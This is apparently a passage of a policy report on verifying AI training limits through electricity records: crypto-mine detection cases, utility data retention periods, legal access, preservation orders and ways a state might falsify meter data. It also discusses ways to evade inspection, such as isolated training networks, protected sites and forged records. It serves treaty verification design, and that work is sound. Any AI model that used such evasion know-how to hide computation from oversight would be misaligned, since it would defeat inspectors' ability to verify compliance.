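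Searches for illegal cryptocurrency mines are the closest modern comparison, because the target is also a building full of computers running day and night. Malaysia has run one of the largest such searches. Its national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises that used electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of 4.57 billion ringgit (more than a billion US dollars), according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025).

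Most of these miners were stealing power by bypassing or tampering with their meters. The utility began installing meters at local substations, where a transformer feeds a group of customers. If more energy passes through the transformer than the customers' own meters record, someone is taking power without paying. Smart meters, which send readings to the utility automatically, also helped it detect tampering. The utility keeps a database of suspected owners and tenants and uses it to choose which premises to inspect.

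To find the right building, investigators then used drones and handheld thermal devices to look for unusual heat (Malay Mail, 2026). *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* (Ngo, 2025) reports that some cases began when neighbors complained about strange bird sounds, which were recordings that miners played to mask the noise of their machines.

Most of the mines were small. According to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, about 25 per raid. A mining machine typically draws 1.5 to 3.5 kW, depending on its age, so the average raid shut down a load of roughly 40 to 90 kW. That is below 100 kW, the load at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider power monitoring useless.

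The two findings are compatible because the Malaysian utility was mainly looking for missing energy. A 60 kW load is unremarkable, but it stands out at a local transformer if no customer's meter records it. A state's secret data center could pay its bills, leaving no gap between the transformer's reading and the customers' meters. The Malaysian utility also wanted to find the mines because they were costing it money, and it had police support. An inspector facing an uncooperative state might have to persuade a utility that had orders to keep quiet.

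The figures don't show what share of the mines the campaign found. Malay Mail reports that cases of theft detected among smart-meter users rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, which the energy minister credited to better detection, but theft may also have increased. Losses in these cases averaged about 8,000 ringgit, compared with 330,000 per mining site in the larger count, so many of them probably didn't involve large mines.

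### China's mines, and an official who hid one

Chinese utilities have caught miners in similar ways. In Tianjin, losses on one power line rose to 28%, and investigators found that a customer had short-circuited its meter's junction box, according to South China Morning Post's *Tianjin police seize 600 bitcoin mining computers*. In Zhenjiang, a power company warned police about several buildings with low meter readings, according to Xu's *Jiangsu Police Bust Crypto Collective That Stole USD2.9 Million in Electricity* (2019). After two months, police found about 4,000 machines in nine rented factories, according to Global Times' *Chinese police seize 4,000 Bitcoin mining computers over electricity theft* (2019).

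In September 2021 China banned new mining projects nationwide, and authorities began looking for miners who paid for their electricity as well as those who stole it. Jiangsu province searched internet traffic for connections to mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work. Forkast reported that the province found 4,502 internet addresses linked to mining, which together used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages about 11 MW, similar to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for a single site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but spread over thousands of addresses at about 2.4 kW each. Loads that small would be practically impossible to pick out of electricity records. According to Fortune (2021), about a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, where the miners' consumption would have been a small part of the electricity bill.

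An inspector looking for AI training probably couldn't use the same method. Miners have to stay in contact with their pool, but the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can disconnect the training network from the outside world altogether.

China hasn't eliminated bitcoin mining, even with access to its own grid companies and internet providers. By the end of October 2025 it again had 14% of the world's bitcoin mining, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that the industry moved off-grid after the ban but never fully left the country. Some local governments may have tolerated the mines, especially where there was cheap power to sell, so continued mining doesn't necessarily mean that the authorities couldn't find them.

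Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, protected a company that ran 160,000 cryptocurrency mining machines between 2017 and 2020. The machines used 10% of the city's electricity, according to Silicon UK's *China Ex-Official Publicly Shamed Over Crypto Corruption*. The company passed itself off as a cloud computing business, and Xiao told it to put on a show when other officials came to inspect. He also had government departments fabricate statistics and record the company's electricity use under a different category, as VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison* reports.

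The local utility almost certainly noticed a customer that used a tenth of the city's power. The mine stayed hidden for years because the city's most powerful official protected it, and it came to light only when higher authorities investigated him. A national government could protect a site from treaty inspectors in the same way, with no higher authority to overrule it.

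## How long the records are kept

A utility can hand over only the readings it still has, even if it cooperates fully. Retention periods range from ten days to ten years or more, depending on why the utility collected the data. Engineers usually study a fault within days or weeks, customers may dispute a bill months later, and auditors may ask for accounts after several years.

Three different retention periods are easy to confuse. A recording device overwrites its oldest readings when its memory is full. The company that owns the device may copy the readings to an archive and keep them for as long as it likes. The law may also set a minimum, usually only for some companies and some records. Data with a legal minimum of ten days may still exist years later, but a company that keeps three years of data by habit can cut that to three weeks without breaking any rule.

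### Waveforms and phasors

The law requires companies to keep the most detailed recordings for the shortest time. *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (2026), by Québec's reliability coordinator (Coordonnateur de la fiabilité), reprints the current version of NERC's recording standard, PRC-002-5. Under that standard, companies must be able to retrieve fault recordings and continuous disturbance recordings for ten calendar days, counting the day of the recording. They have 30 days to deliver recordings that grid authorities request. A newer standard for wind, solar and battery plants, PRC-028-1, requires recordings to be retrievable for 20 days instead of ten.

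PRC-002-5 also contains a three-year "evidence retention" period, which covers proof that the company complied with the standard, not how long it must keep the recordings. A station drawing or an equipment specification can be enough proof, so a company can meet the three-year requirement without having any waveforms from last month.

ERCOT's *Section 6* (2026), the part of its operating guide on disturbance monitoring, sets separate retention periods for Texas. Companies must keep PMU data for a rolling 20 days and data from other continuous recorders for ten. Fault recordings must be kept for 20 days if the recorder dates from after June 1, 2024, and for ten if it is older. But once a company has supplied a recording to ERCOT or NERC for the analysis of an event, it must keep that recording for three years. Data from the few seconds around an investigated fault can therefore be kept about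 fifty times as long as data from the weeks of normal operation before and after it.

ERCOT can require PMUs and fault recorders at any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more. The 42 MW site in the earlier example is below that threshold, but ERCOT can also require recorders wherever 20 MW or more of load has changed abruptly after a fault.

Recorders sometimes fail to store readings. Owners in Texas must check at least every 60 days that a recorder is storing usable data, unless they have an automatic alarm. After finding a failure, they have 90 days to repair it or send ERCOT a repair plan. A recorder that failed just after a check could therefore stay out of service for 150 days, long enough to miss an entire 90-day run, without its owner breaking the rule. An inspector who finds such a gap should ask for the maintenance records before suspecting concealment.

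### How long utilities actually keep PMU data

Many utilities keep PMU data far longer than they have to. In a 2015 survey by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, only about half of the participants answered the questions about how long they kept data. Of those, about half kept PMU data for three years and about half for 30 days (Myrda 2016, *Better ways to manage data*). Many utilities kept recordings of grid events permanently.

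The North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI), a group of utilities, manufacturers and researchers, ran a similar survey in 2019, in which 14 respondents gave archive lengths (NASPI, 2020). Two kept less than half a year of data, two about one year, three about two years, five about three years, one about four and one seven. These were volunteers from a group devoted to PMUs, so the average utility may well keep less. But both surveys are old, and storage has become cheaper since. Dominion's engineers, who traced a data center's rhythms in 2025, had about a year of PMU data to search.

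Nine of the 17 organizations in the NASPI survey limited their archives by size rather than duration. When such an archive is full, each new day of data replaces the oldest day. If a utility doubles the number of PMUs without adding storage, the archive goes back only half as far. New recording requirements for data centers could therefore shorten the history available for older sites.

Ten of the utilities that responded kept raw readings, six compressed them, and two downsampled them, storing fewer readings per second than the instrument produced. The detector built by Kimpson and colleagues needs two readings a second, so downsampling does little harm to the cadence as long as the archive keeps that many.

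The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a US federal agency that runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, stored 60 readings a second from 70 PMUs in 2016 and 2017. According to *BPA Synchrophasor Archive Strategy* (Faris, 2019), the data took up 32.3 terabytes (TB) in 1,042,354 files of one minute each. Those two years contain 1,052,640 minutes, so about seven days of data are missing, which suggests that small gaps are normal even in a well-run archive.

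Bonneville also made a summary containing only the lowest, average and highest value of each measurement in every minute. The summary took up 112 gigabytes (GB), less than 1/280 of the original. Engineers use it to find interesting periods and then open the raw files for those periods.

If only a summary like this survived, the record for each minute at the example site, whose load swings between 34 and 46 MW, would show a minimum of 34, a maximum of 46 and an average of 42. An inspector could still tell to the minute when the run started, ended and was interrupted, and could see the size of the swing. They could also work out from the average that the load spent about two-thirds of its time at the upper level, which fits Ko and Zhu's description of training. They could not tell how often the load swung, because a swing every second and a swing every five seconds would produce the same three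 numbers.

### Meter readings and accounts

Part 125 of the federal energy rules sets the retention schedule for US utilities under the jurisdiction of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which doesn't cover many city-owned utilities or most utilities in Texas. eCFR's *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees* doesn't mention interval data. The schedule dates from FERC's *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees, Natural Gas Companies* (2000), which amended the older rules to reduce the burden on companies, and it still refers to paper charts and "demand meter record cards".

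Utilities must keep those cards for one year. They must keep any substitute for a listed record for as long as they would have had to keep the original, so the one-year minimum probably applies to the interval data that replaced the cards. State regulators can require a longer period, and FERC can allow a shorter one if the company shows that the public doesn't need the record.

Other records are kept longer but contain less about any one customer. Substation logs and the system operator's daily logs must be kept for at least three years. Summaries of monthly revenue are kept for five years, but they cover whole classes of customers, so a single data center usually can't be distinguished within the total. General ledgers and most subsidiary ledgers are kept for ten years, and transformer histories are kept for the life of the transformer.

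In Great Britain, electricity market participants and their agents must keep their data for at least 40 months, according to *Section U*, a guide from Elexon, the company that administers the electricity balancing code. The minimum follows from the timetable for settling disputes. Participants can dispute the figures for a given day up to 20 months afterward, and recalculations can continue until month 28. Participants and their agents must keep the data in working systems for those 28 months. For the next 12 they can use any format, provided they can produce the data within ten working days. The guide is older than the version of the code that took effect on September 28, 2026, Elexon's *BSC Section U*. The new version still has a clause on data retention, and an inspector should confirm the figure there.

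An archive that wasn't created for inspectors can be cut back for reasons unrelated to them, as a recent British proposal shows. Market participants exchange the messages used for half-hourly settlement through a shared platform, which archives them for two years. In Elexon's *DIP CR 0020 ‘Decreasing the Retention Period for the DIP Archive’* (2026), the platform's manager proposed cutting this to 90 days because storage and indexing costs were rising. Most of the 20 organizations that replied objected, and some had needed messages more than 90 days old. As of late May the manager was looking at alternatives, with no change expected before July 2027. The proposal would remove only the central copy of older messages, since users must be able to store two years of messages themselves.

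The table puts the periods side by side. "Unknown" means that the period remains to be established, and a rule may well exist.

| Record | Memory in the device | Company archive in practice | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault waveforms | At least 10 or 20 days in Texas if stored only there | Often permanent for notable events | 10 days (NERC); 10 or 20 days in Texas, 3 years after a request |
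| PMU data | At least 20 days in Texas if stored only there | 2 weeks to 7 years, most often about 3 years | 10 days where NERC requires a recorder; 20 days in Texas |
| Control-room telemetry | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Interval data, US utilities under FERC | Unknown | Unknown | Probably 1 year |
| Settlement data, Great Britain | Unknown | Unknown | 40 months |
| Settlement data, ERCOT and PJM | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
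| Interval data, European Union and China | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Substation and operator logs, US | Not applicable | Unknown | 3 years |
| Monthly revenue by customer class, US | Not applicable | Unknown | 5 years |
| General and most subsidiary ledgers, US | Not applicable | Unknown | 10 years |

Telemetry is the most important gap, since utilities do archive it. The three-year rule for operators' logs does not fill this gap, because those logs record what happened on a shift rather than the underlying stream of readings.

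### Three months, two years and seven years later

Suppose the 90-day run on 32,000 H100s took place at a US site with a PMU on its line, and an inspector arrives three months after it ended. The readings are between three and six months old. The legally required retention period for PMU data and waveforms expired long ago, but 12 of the 14 utilities in the NASPI survey would still have PMU data for the whole run, so the inspector has a good chance of seeing the cadence. If the utility follows the 30-day practice that was common in 2015, it will have already deleted that data. The interval data should be complete, because even the oldest readings are well within the probable one-year minimum. The inspector can therefore count on an energy total of about 90 GWh, the shape of the plateau and most of the interruptions.

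After two years, the readings are 24 to 27 months old, and the utility may lawfully have deleted the interval data a year earlier. Seven of the 14 archives in the survey would still contain PMU data for the entire run, and three more might contain some or all of it. Substation and operator logs would still exist and may mention large changes in load or work on the site's connection. If the run took place in Texas and coincided with a fault that ERCOT investigated, the recording from that moment would also survive. A British inspector would be much better off, because every half-hourly reading would still be within the 28 months of ready access.

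After seven years, every legal minimum retention period for measurements has expired in both countries. The one utility with a seven-year archive would have deleted the last of the run's data around the time the inspector arrived. Two respondents in the NASPI survey said their archives kept growing, so they might still have all of the run's data.

Otherwise the inspector has only accounts and equipment records. A ten-year ledger may show what the site paid each month, if it lists customers separately. Dividing the payment by the published rate gives a rough energy total, though bills for large customers also depend on peak demand. Engineering drawings and transformer histories show how much power the connection could carry. A site with transformers rated for 20 MW can't have drawn 42 MW from the grid for 90 days, but a 100 MW rating shows only that a large run was possible.

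### Whether the most revealing records disappear first

The legal minimums are longer for coarser records, from ten days for waveforms to ten years for ledgers. Actual archives often don't follow this order, even though detailed records take up more space. A US utility that keeps PMU data for three years and interval data for the required one year would lose the coarser interval data first. Fault waveforms, the most detailed records of all, may be kept permanently if engineers found the event interesting.

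The legal periods reflect how long someone in the electricity business is likely to need the record. The size of the data is a poor explanation for them. Ten years of 15-minute readings from one meter come to about 350,000 numbers, which take up only a few megabytes, yet the US minimum for keeping them is probably one year.

Whether a record survives therefore depends heavily on the particular utility. Before interpreting a missing record, the inspector should find out what the same utility kept for its other customers. Missing PMU readings for one data center need an explanation if the utility has three years of data for every other line, but not if it deletes all PMU data after 30 days. If a US utility loses a record on the federal schedule before its retention period ends, it must send FERC a certified statement within 90 days of discovering the loss, which gives the inspector another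 way to check.

### Preservation orders

The quickest remedy is to order a utility to stop deleting records. US rules already include similar requirements. Under Part 125, a utility involved in litigation, a complaint or a government proceeding must keep all relevant records, even if the retention schedule would otherwise let it destroy them. NERC's enforcement authorities can also direct a company to keep specific compliance evidence for longer during an investigation. It is unclear whether an international inspection would count as a government proceeding, so a state that joined an agreement would probably need to settle this in its own law.

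An order can only save readings that still exist, so its timing matters a great deal when the device stores only 20 days of them. If the order arrives on day 60 of a 90-day run, the device still has the readings from day 41 onward, and the inspector eventually gets the last 50 days of the run. If it arrives ten days after the run ended, only the last ten days of the run survive, which is plenty for detecting the cadence but not enough for measuring the size of the whole run. If it arrives 20 days after the run ended, no readings from the run remain.

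A preservation order doesn't disclose any data, so a state has less reason to refuse it than a request for the readings. But a state that wanted the readings deleted could let that happen by taking three weeks to consider the preservation request. The order also tells the utility, and perhaps the data center, which site is under suspicion. An agreement could reduce both problems by making preservation automatic for every declared site in a country as soon as an inspectorate opens any inquiry there.

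### Longer retention by agreement

A standing requirement to keep the data would remove the need to request it before it is deleted, and storage would cost little. Ten readings a second for ten years come to 3.16 billion readings. With a four-byte power value and an eight-byte time stamp for each, they take up 38 GB, less than many phones can store. A full PMU record also contains voltages and currents. Bonneville's files use about 122 bytes per reading from each PMU, so ten years of data from one site would need about 0.4 TB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

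Ten years of full records from 1,325 sites, the top of Pilz and Heim's range for the number of data centers above 10 MW, would take about 510 TB. Bonneville alone was planning to store 200 TB in 2019. By then, engineers were debating retention periods much longer than ten or 20 days, and a speaker whose workshop slides appear in NASPI (2019) urged utilities to keep every measurement forever, without compression that loses detail.

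Storing the files may cost less than making them searchable. Elexon attributes much of the rising cost of the British archive to its search index. Bonneville avoided an elaborate index by putting the date and time in each file's name. That would suit an inspector, who mostly needs to find records for one site and one period.

Keeping records longer is of limited use if no one can interpret them later. Myrda warns that a utility without good descriptions of its data may be unable to reuse them after a few years. An agreement should therefore also cover the meter's multiplier, the instrument's filter settings and a list of which channel measures which line. It should set a minimum reading rate too, or a utility could comply by keeping ten years of hourly averages. Part 125 offers a model for keeping files readable, since it requires companies to check every transfer to new storage media and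 to keep the software and hardware needed to read the old media.

None of this would recover readings from before the agreement took effect. To preserve those, negotiators could ask for a freeze on deletion at the start of talks, when most existing PMU archives would still go back months or years.

### Copies lodged abroad

Even if a utility keeps its records longer, the only copy is still in the country under inspection. The utility could instead send a copy of its readings to an inspectorate or a neutral state as it makes them. At ten full readings a second, one site produces about 105 megabytes a day, which an ordinary office internet connection can handle.

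A state that didn't want foreigners to see the readings could encrypt them and keep the key until an inspection began. The recipient would then have a copy that no one at home could delete, but the state could still refuse to hand over the key. The parties could reduce that risk by giving part of the key to a third country in advance.

A cheaper option is for the utility to send only a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the file of readings that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the site's consumption. If the utility later produces the readings, the inspector can recalculate the hash to confirm that they haven't changed since it was sent. But a hash can't restore a deleted file, so this option works only if the utility is also required to keep the readings. Neither method helps if the readings were already false when the utility sent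 them or their hash.

Daily delivery also lets the inspector learn of a loss sooner. Otherwise, an archive the utility deleted or a recorder that failed may go unnoticed until someone asks for the data years later. If a day's file doesn't arrive abroad, the recipient knows the next morning and can ask for it while the device still has 19 days of readings in its memory.

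## Who can release the records

Several organizations usually hold records about a single data center. The utility has the interval data, the grid operator has a copy of the telemetry and the market settlement data, and the transmission company, sometimes a separate firm, has the PMU and fault recordings. Each has its own reasons for refusing to share its records, most of them unrelated to AI.

### What stops a release

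Customer confidentiality is the most common obstacle and the easiest to remove. US state rules generally bar a utility from releasing a customer's usage data unless the customer consents or a court or agency demands the data. A data center operator that wants to prove its site was idle can consent. Many US utilities already offer a service called Green Button, which can send interval data directly to a third party the customer chooses, so an inspector can receive the data without the data center handling them. But customers can release only their own usage data, and the grid companies own the telemetry and PMU recordings.

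Unless the customer consents, regulators usually let utilities publish only combined figures. Under Colorado's "15/15" rule, a published total must cover at least 15 customers, none of which accounts for more than 15% of it. The 42 MW site in the earlier example could appear only in a total of 280 MW or more, from which an inspector could learn very little about the site.

Nondisclosure agreements can also restrict the release of records. Data center companies often ask utilities and local governments to sign them before discussing a project, and they can cover the site's expected load, its electricity price and even the company's name. They normally allow disclosures the law requires, so they wouldn't block an inspector who had a legal right to the records. However, the utility might have to notify its customer first, which could give the customer time to alter its own logs, though not the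 utility's meter data.

Security rules protect information that would help someone attack the grid. FERC can designate engineering details as critical energy infrastructure information, which exempts them from public-records requests. Anyone who wants to see them must explain why and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A site's monthly consumption is unlikely to qualify, but a PMU file labeled with line and substation names might, and the settings at which a data center disconnects during a fault might too.

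State secrecy is the hardest obstacle, because the government that would have to lift it may be the one under suspicion. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Under the same law, Chinese authorities handle such requests according to treaties China has joined, so an agreement could create a legal way to release the records. Any government could still classify the records of a data center that its military uses.

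### Private, public and state-owned utilities

Public-records laws don't normally apply to investor-owned utilities such as Dominion, which serve roughly seven in ten US electricity customers. State regulators can demand these utilities' data, but often keep commercially sensitive filings under seal. Without the customer's consent, an inspector would need a legal order to get the records, and large data center companies can afford to fight one.

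City-owned utilities have to answer public-records requests, with some exemptions. Texas law lets public power utilities withhold customers' usage as a competitive matter. Litigation can also delay a release. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from obtaining Google's water use, which the city treated as a trade secret. It dropped the case a little over a year later and released annual figures showing that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. A US utility could lawfully delete its interval data during a delay that long, unless someone had ordered it to preserve them.

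In China, the central government owns State Grid, which supplies more than 1.1 billion people. The company can quickly put its customers' data to official use. In February 2020, its subsidiary in Zhejiang province used companies' electricity consumption to compile an index of how many had resumed work after the first COVID-19 shutdowns. Finding one data center's records would be a much smaller task.

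Because the state owns the grid operators in China, the government could give an inspector their records within days, but no outside court or regulator could make it do so. State ownership also makes the data harder to trust. In the United States, the federal government might support an inspection and still have to wait while a company fought the release in court.

### How authorities get meter data at home

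US investigators often obtain electricity records with a subpoena, a written demand that doesn't require the evidence of a crime needed for a search warrant. In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012), a federal appeals court made an Alaskan cooperative give drug investigators the records of three customers. But the judges suggested that a company's promise of confidentiality might sometimes justify resisting a subpoena. A data center with a nondisclosure agreement would probably make that argument.

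More detailed data can have stronger protection. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), residents of an Illinois city objected to new meters that recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes instead of monthly. A federal appeals court held that collecting these readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment because they could reveal what people were doing at home. The court found the search reasonable because the city's utility wanted the data to run its grid and wasn't looking for crimes. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the intervals were shorter or the police had easier access.

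The Naperville ruling wouldn't directly block an inspection of a data center, because a data center isn't a home and businesses have weaker privacy rights. But an inspector would want readings hundreds of times finer than Naperville's and would be looking for violations, so a US court would probably want a statute authorizing the inspection.

For about a decade, Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers with high electricity use, sometimes covering whole postal districts, to help them find cannabis growers. A community group called the Asian American Liberation Network sued in 2022, along with other plaintiffs. In November 2025 a California judge ruled that the program violated a state privacy law. The law allows disclosure for an ongoing investigation, but the judge held that searching everyone's records in the hope of finding a suspect didn't count as one.

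That distinction matters for the two uses of electricity records in an AI agreement. A request about one declared site resembles the Alaskan subpoena. A search for undeclared sites means going through the records of every large customer in a region, as the Sacramento police did, and would need explicit legal authority. Limiting the search to loads above 1 MW would help, because it would leave out almost every household.

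### Official surveys

Governments also collect energy data for statistics. In the United States, the federal agency responsible is the Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA (2025) lists ten regular surveys of the companies that produce, deliver and sell electricity, but none has measured data centers as a group. Even the national total for data center electricity use is an estimate, which the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculated from equipment shipments and models of how much power each device uses.

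In early 2024, EIA obtained emergency approval for a mandatory six-month survey of 82 cryptocurrency mining companies. According to the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory firm, the survey covered facility information, energy use and demand, and a count of installed equipment. An inspector could use almost exactly that combination for the power accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose. But the mining company Riot Platforms and a Texas trade group sued, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public comment. A judge temporarily blocked the survey. EIA settled within days, dropped the survey and agreed to destroy any answers it had received.

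The agency has been more careful with data centers. In March 2026 EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys after identifying 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that the pilots asked for annual electricity use, on-site generation and power usage effectiveness, and that a mandatory national survey would follow. Voluntary surveys of this industry can get a poor response. In *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, Martinez (2026) reported that fewer than a third of the companies replied to a state agency.

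On November 27, EIA proposed an annual survey of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027, and that the notice doesn't say whether companies must answer. The 1 MW threshold would include a site with about 1,000 H100s and is far below the 50 MW at which NERC's proposed standards would apply.

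An inspector couldn't see individual companies' answers to the EIA survey, however. EIA would collect them under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, which allows only statistical uses unless the respondent consents, and officials who disclose them can go to prison. Confidentiality encourages companies to answer honestly, and an agreement that broke it could damage other government surveys. Requiring a separate declaration to the inspectorate would be better.

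Congress has also expanded what utilities must report. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*. The act requires EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, which utilities use to report their annual sales, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Before the law passed, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reported from a Senate fact sheet that utilities would have to list their sales to data centers separately. EIA already publishes many Form 861 figures for each utility. If it also publishes data center sales this way, the figure for a utility with only one data center would show that site's annual consumption.

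Since 2024, the European Union has required annual reports from data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment. The reports include the site's total energy use and the part that went to computing equipment. An inspector with both figures could calculate the site's overhead factor for that year. The Commission and national governments see each site's figures but publish only totals for countries and the EU. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, which would be a gap in an arms-control agreement.

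### What the transparency debate asks for

*We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that utilities can't themselves break a site's load down into computing and cooling. Maksimov, an analyst at ARI, wants Congress to make reporting to EIA mandatory, with separate figures for training and inference. The paper cites a 2024 review of 13 large operators, in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' use separately from their other electricity use.

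A split between training and inference would be the operator's own claim, but an inspector could check this dated statement against other records. In the United States, a company can also face penalties for lying to a federal agency. Maksimov suggests that EIA aggregate and anonymize the figures before publishing them, so an inspector would need access to the original filings.

The AI Now Institute's *Oversight* goes further on publication, calling for monthly public reports of each new development's electricity use and a ban on nondisclosure agreements in utility and grid operator proceedings. In a letter published by Warren's office (2026), Senators Warren and Josh Hawley urged EIA to require annual reports. Portuondo's *Democrats target data centers’ energy, water use* (2026) describes the Data Center Transparency Act, which two House members introduced in January.

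| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | Electricity data | Who could see one site's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA data center survey | Proposed | Data centers of 1 MW or more | Annual | EIA's statisticians |
| Form 861 change | Law passed, form not yet revised | Utilities | Annual sales to data centers | Possibly the public, if a utility has only one |
| EU reporting duty | In force | Data centers of 500 kW or more | Annual, total and computing equipment | The Commission and national governments |
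| Maksimov's proposal | Not adopted | Data centers | Training and inference separately | EIA |
| AI Now Institute's proposal | Not adopted nationally | Developers of new sites | Monthly total | Everyone |

These measures serve people who plan grids or worry about electricity prices. Annual or monthly totals are often enough for them, but an inspector needs more detail. Suppose a site runs inference at a steady 30 MW, and its load rises to 42 MW for a 90-day training run. Its annual consumption would rise from 263 to 289 GWh, a 10% increase that the operator could attribute to new customers. With the utility's 15-minute data, which contain 35,040 readings for the year, the inspector could see when the load rose and fell.

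### What an agreement would have to add

A foreign inspector has no subpoena power, so the agreement and each country's own law would have to create a right to the records. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model. Its inspectors visit chemical plants and may examine documents they consider relevant to their task. The US law that implements the convention exempts the information they collect from public-records requests and requires a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry.

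An AI agreement should name the records it requires, because a state could meet a general duty to provide "electricity data" with monthly bills. The list would include interval data from every meter on every line into the site, stored telemetry, and phasor measurement unit (PMU) and fault recordings from the site's connection. The inspector would also need the meter's multiplier and test results, a diagram of the connection, and logs of repairs, missing data and deletions. Each item needs a delivery deadline, or a state could comply so slowly that the records became useless.

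The duty to release records should fall on utilities, transmission companies and grid operators as well as on the data center. A data center can't supply telemetry it doesn't have, and its own copy of a bill is weaker evidence than the utility's copy. National law would also have to override nondisclosure agreements and protect a utility from lawsuits by its customer for complying. The data center could keep a right to object, as long as the utility had to preserve the records while a court or arbitrator decided.

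In return, the inspectorate would have to protect what it received. It could limit requests to the connection points of named sites and replace the names of lines and substations with codes, so that nobody could map the grid from its files. It would rarely need neighboring customers' data, even to tell a failed training job from a grid fault, because a voltage record from the site's own connection would usually show the fault. States will also worry about inspectors who work for a rival's intelligence service or an AI company. The agreement could let states reject individual inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and require penalties for leaks.

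### Full traces or summaries

A full trace contains every power reading at the finest interval anyone stored. At ten readings a second, the trace for the 90-day run would have about 78 million numbers. A summary might contain only the monthly energy, the peak load and the positive or negative result of a test for the training cadence.

Companies have good reasons to prefer the summary to the full trace. A competitor could use a full trace to see when a training run began and ended, roughly how many chips it used, how often it failed and how quickly the engineers restarted it. At an inference site, the trace shows how customer demand is growing. A foreign military could use it to learn how a site responds to grid disturbances. A trace of the whole site is too coarse to expose the data inside individual chips, but it still reveals valuable secrets.

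An inspector who receives only a summary can't check how its preparer treated gaps or chose which periods to include, and those choices can change the result. A list of alarms alone would also be misleading. The detector built by Kimpson and colleagues examines five minutes at a time, and there are 25,920 such windows in 90 days. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a site that never trained a model would set off about 260 alarms. A steady rhythm can also have innocent causes, such as batch inference, so the inspector needs to look at the trace around each alarm.

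Nuclear disarmament researchers have worked on a similar conflict. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed an "information barrier", a device that measures a warhead behind a screen and displays only whether it passed an agreed test. Both sides have to trust the device, which is difficult when one of them supplied the warhead and the other can't look at it. Electricity records are easier to handle. The parties could agree on the analysis software in advance, test it on traces from known workloads, and then run it at the utility with inspectors watching, so that the full trace would never leave the building.

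That arrangement would work best if inspectors could also open selected parts of the trace on the same computer. They could leave with the interval data, which reveal much less than the trace, along with the test scores and a written explanation of any section they had examined. Some of those sections should be chosen at random at every declared site. If inspectors looked at detailed data only when they suspected a violation, each request would amount to an accusation, and states would resist it.

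The commercial argument for secrecy also weakens with time. A trace from last month may reveal a product that the company hasn't announced, while one from three years ago mostly reflects the use of obsolete chips. An agreement could therefore let inspectors take full traces away after a fixed delay, as long as it requires the utility to keep them until then.

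## Whether a state could falsify the records

The limit that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated for hidden computation holds only if nobody can forge the power readings. They also assume that any errors are random and average out to zero. That is reasonable for a meter that inspectors install and guard, but may not be true of a utility's old records. If a meter always reads 10% low, the error never averages out, and someone may have edited the records afterward.

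### An operator, a utility or a government

A data center operator acting alone has the least opportunity to falsify the records. It doesn't own the meter, and the utility has a strong reason to look for missing energy because it loses money on every megawatt-hour the meter misses. At an assumed price of $60 per MWh, the electricity for the 90 GWh training run in the earlier example costs about $5.4 million. If the operator bypassed the meter, as cryptocurrency miners in Malaysia did, the utility could find the missing energy with its own instruments upstream.

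A utility that helps the data center's operator can change the meter's settings, the stored readings and the bill together. But it still has to buy the hidden 90 GWh, and the generators that sold it have records of the sale. The grid operator also has its own telemetry and settlement data. To explain the gap between the energy it bought and the energy it sold, the utility would have to claim higher losses or add the energy to other customers' accounts.

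A government can direct the utility, the grid operator and the power plants to report the same false figures, most easily where it owns them. It can't change records that other countries hold, or readings from instruments it doesn't control. It also has to involve many people, including metering technicians, control-room engineers, accountants and plant managers, any of whom could make a mistake or talk to an inspector.

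### Where a false value could enter

A meter takes a reading, a communications link carries it to the utility, the utility archives it, and someone may then summarize it before it reaches an inspector. For each stage, the table shows what would become false if someone interfered and which records would then conflict with the false value.

| Stage | What becomes false | Records that would conflict |
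|---|---|---|
| Meter | The readings, and every bill and total based on them | A second meter, telemetry, the energy entering the substation |
| Transmission of readings | The utility's copy | The meter's own memory and running total, telemetry |
| Archive | The stored history | Bills already sent, market settlement data, backups, copies lodged abroad |
| Summary | Only what the inspector receives | All the underlying readings |

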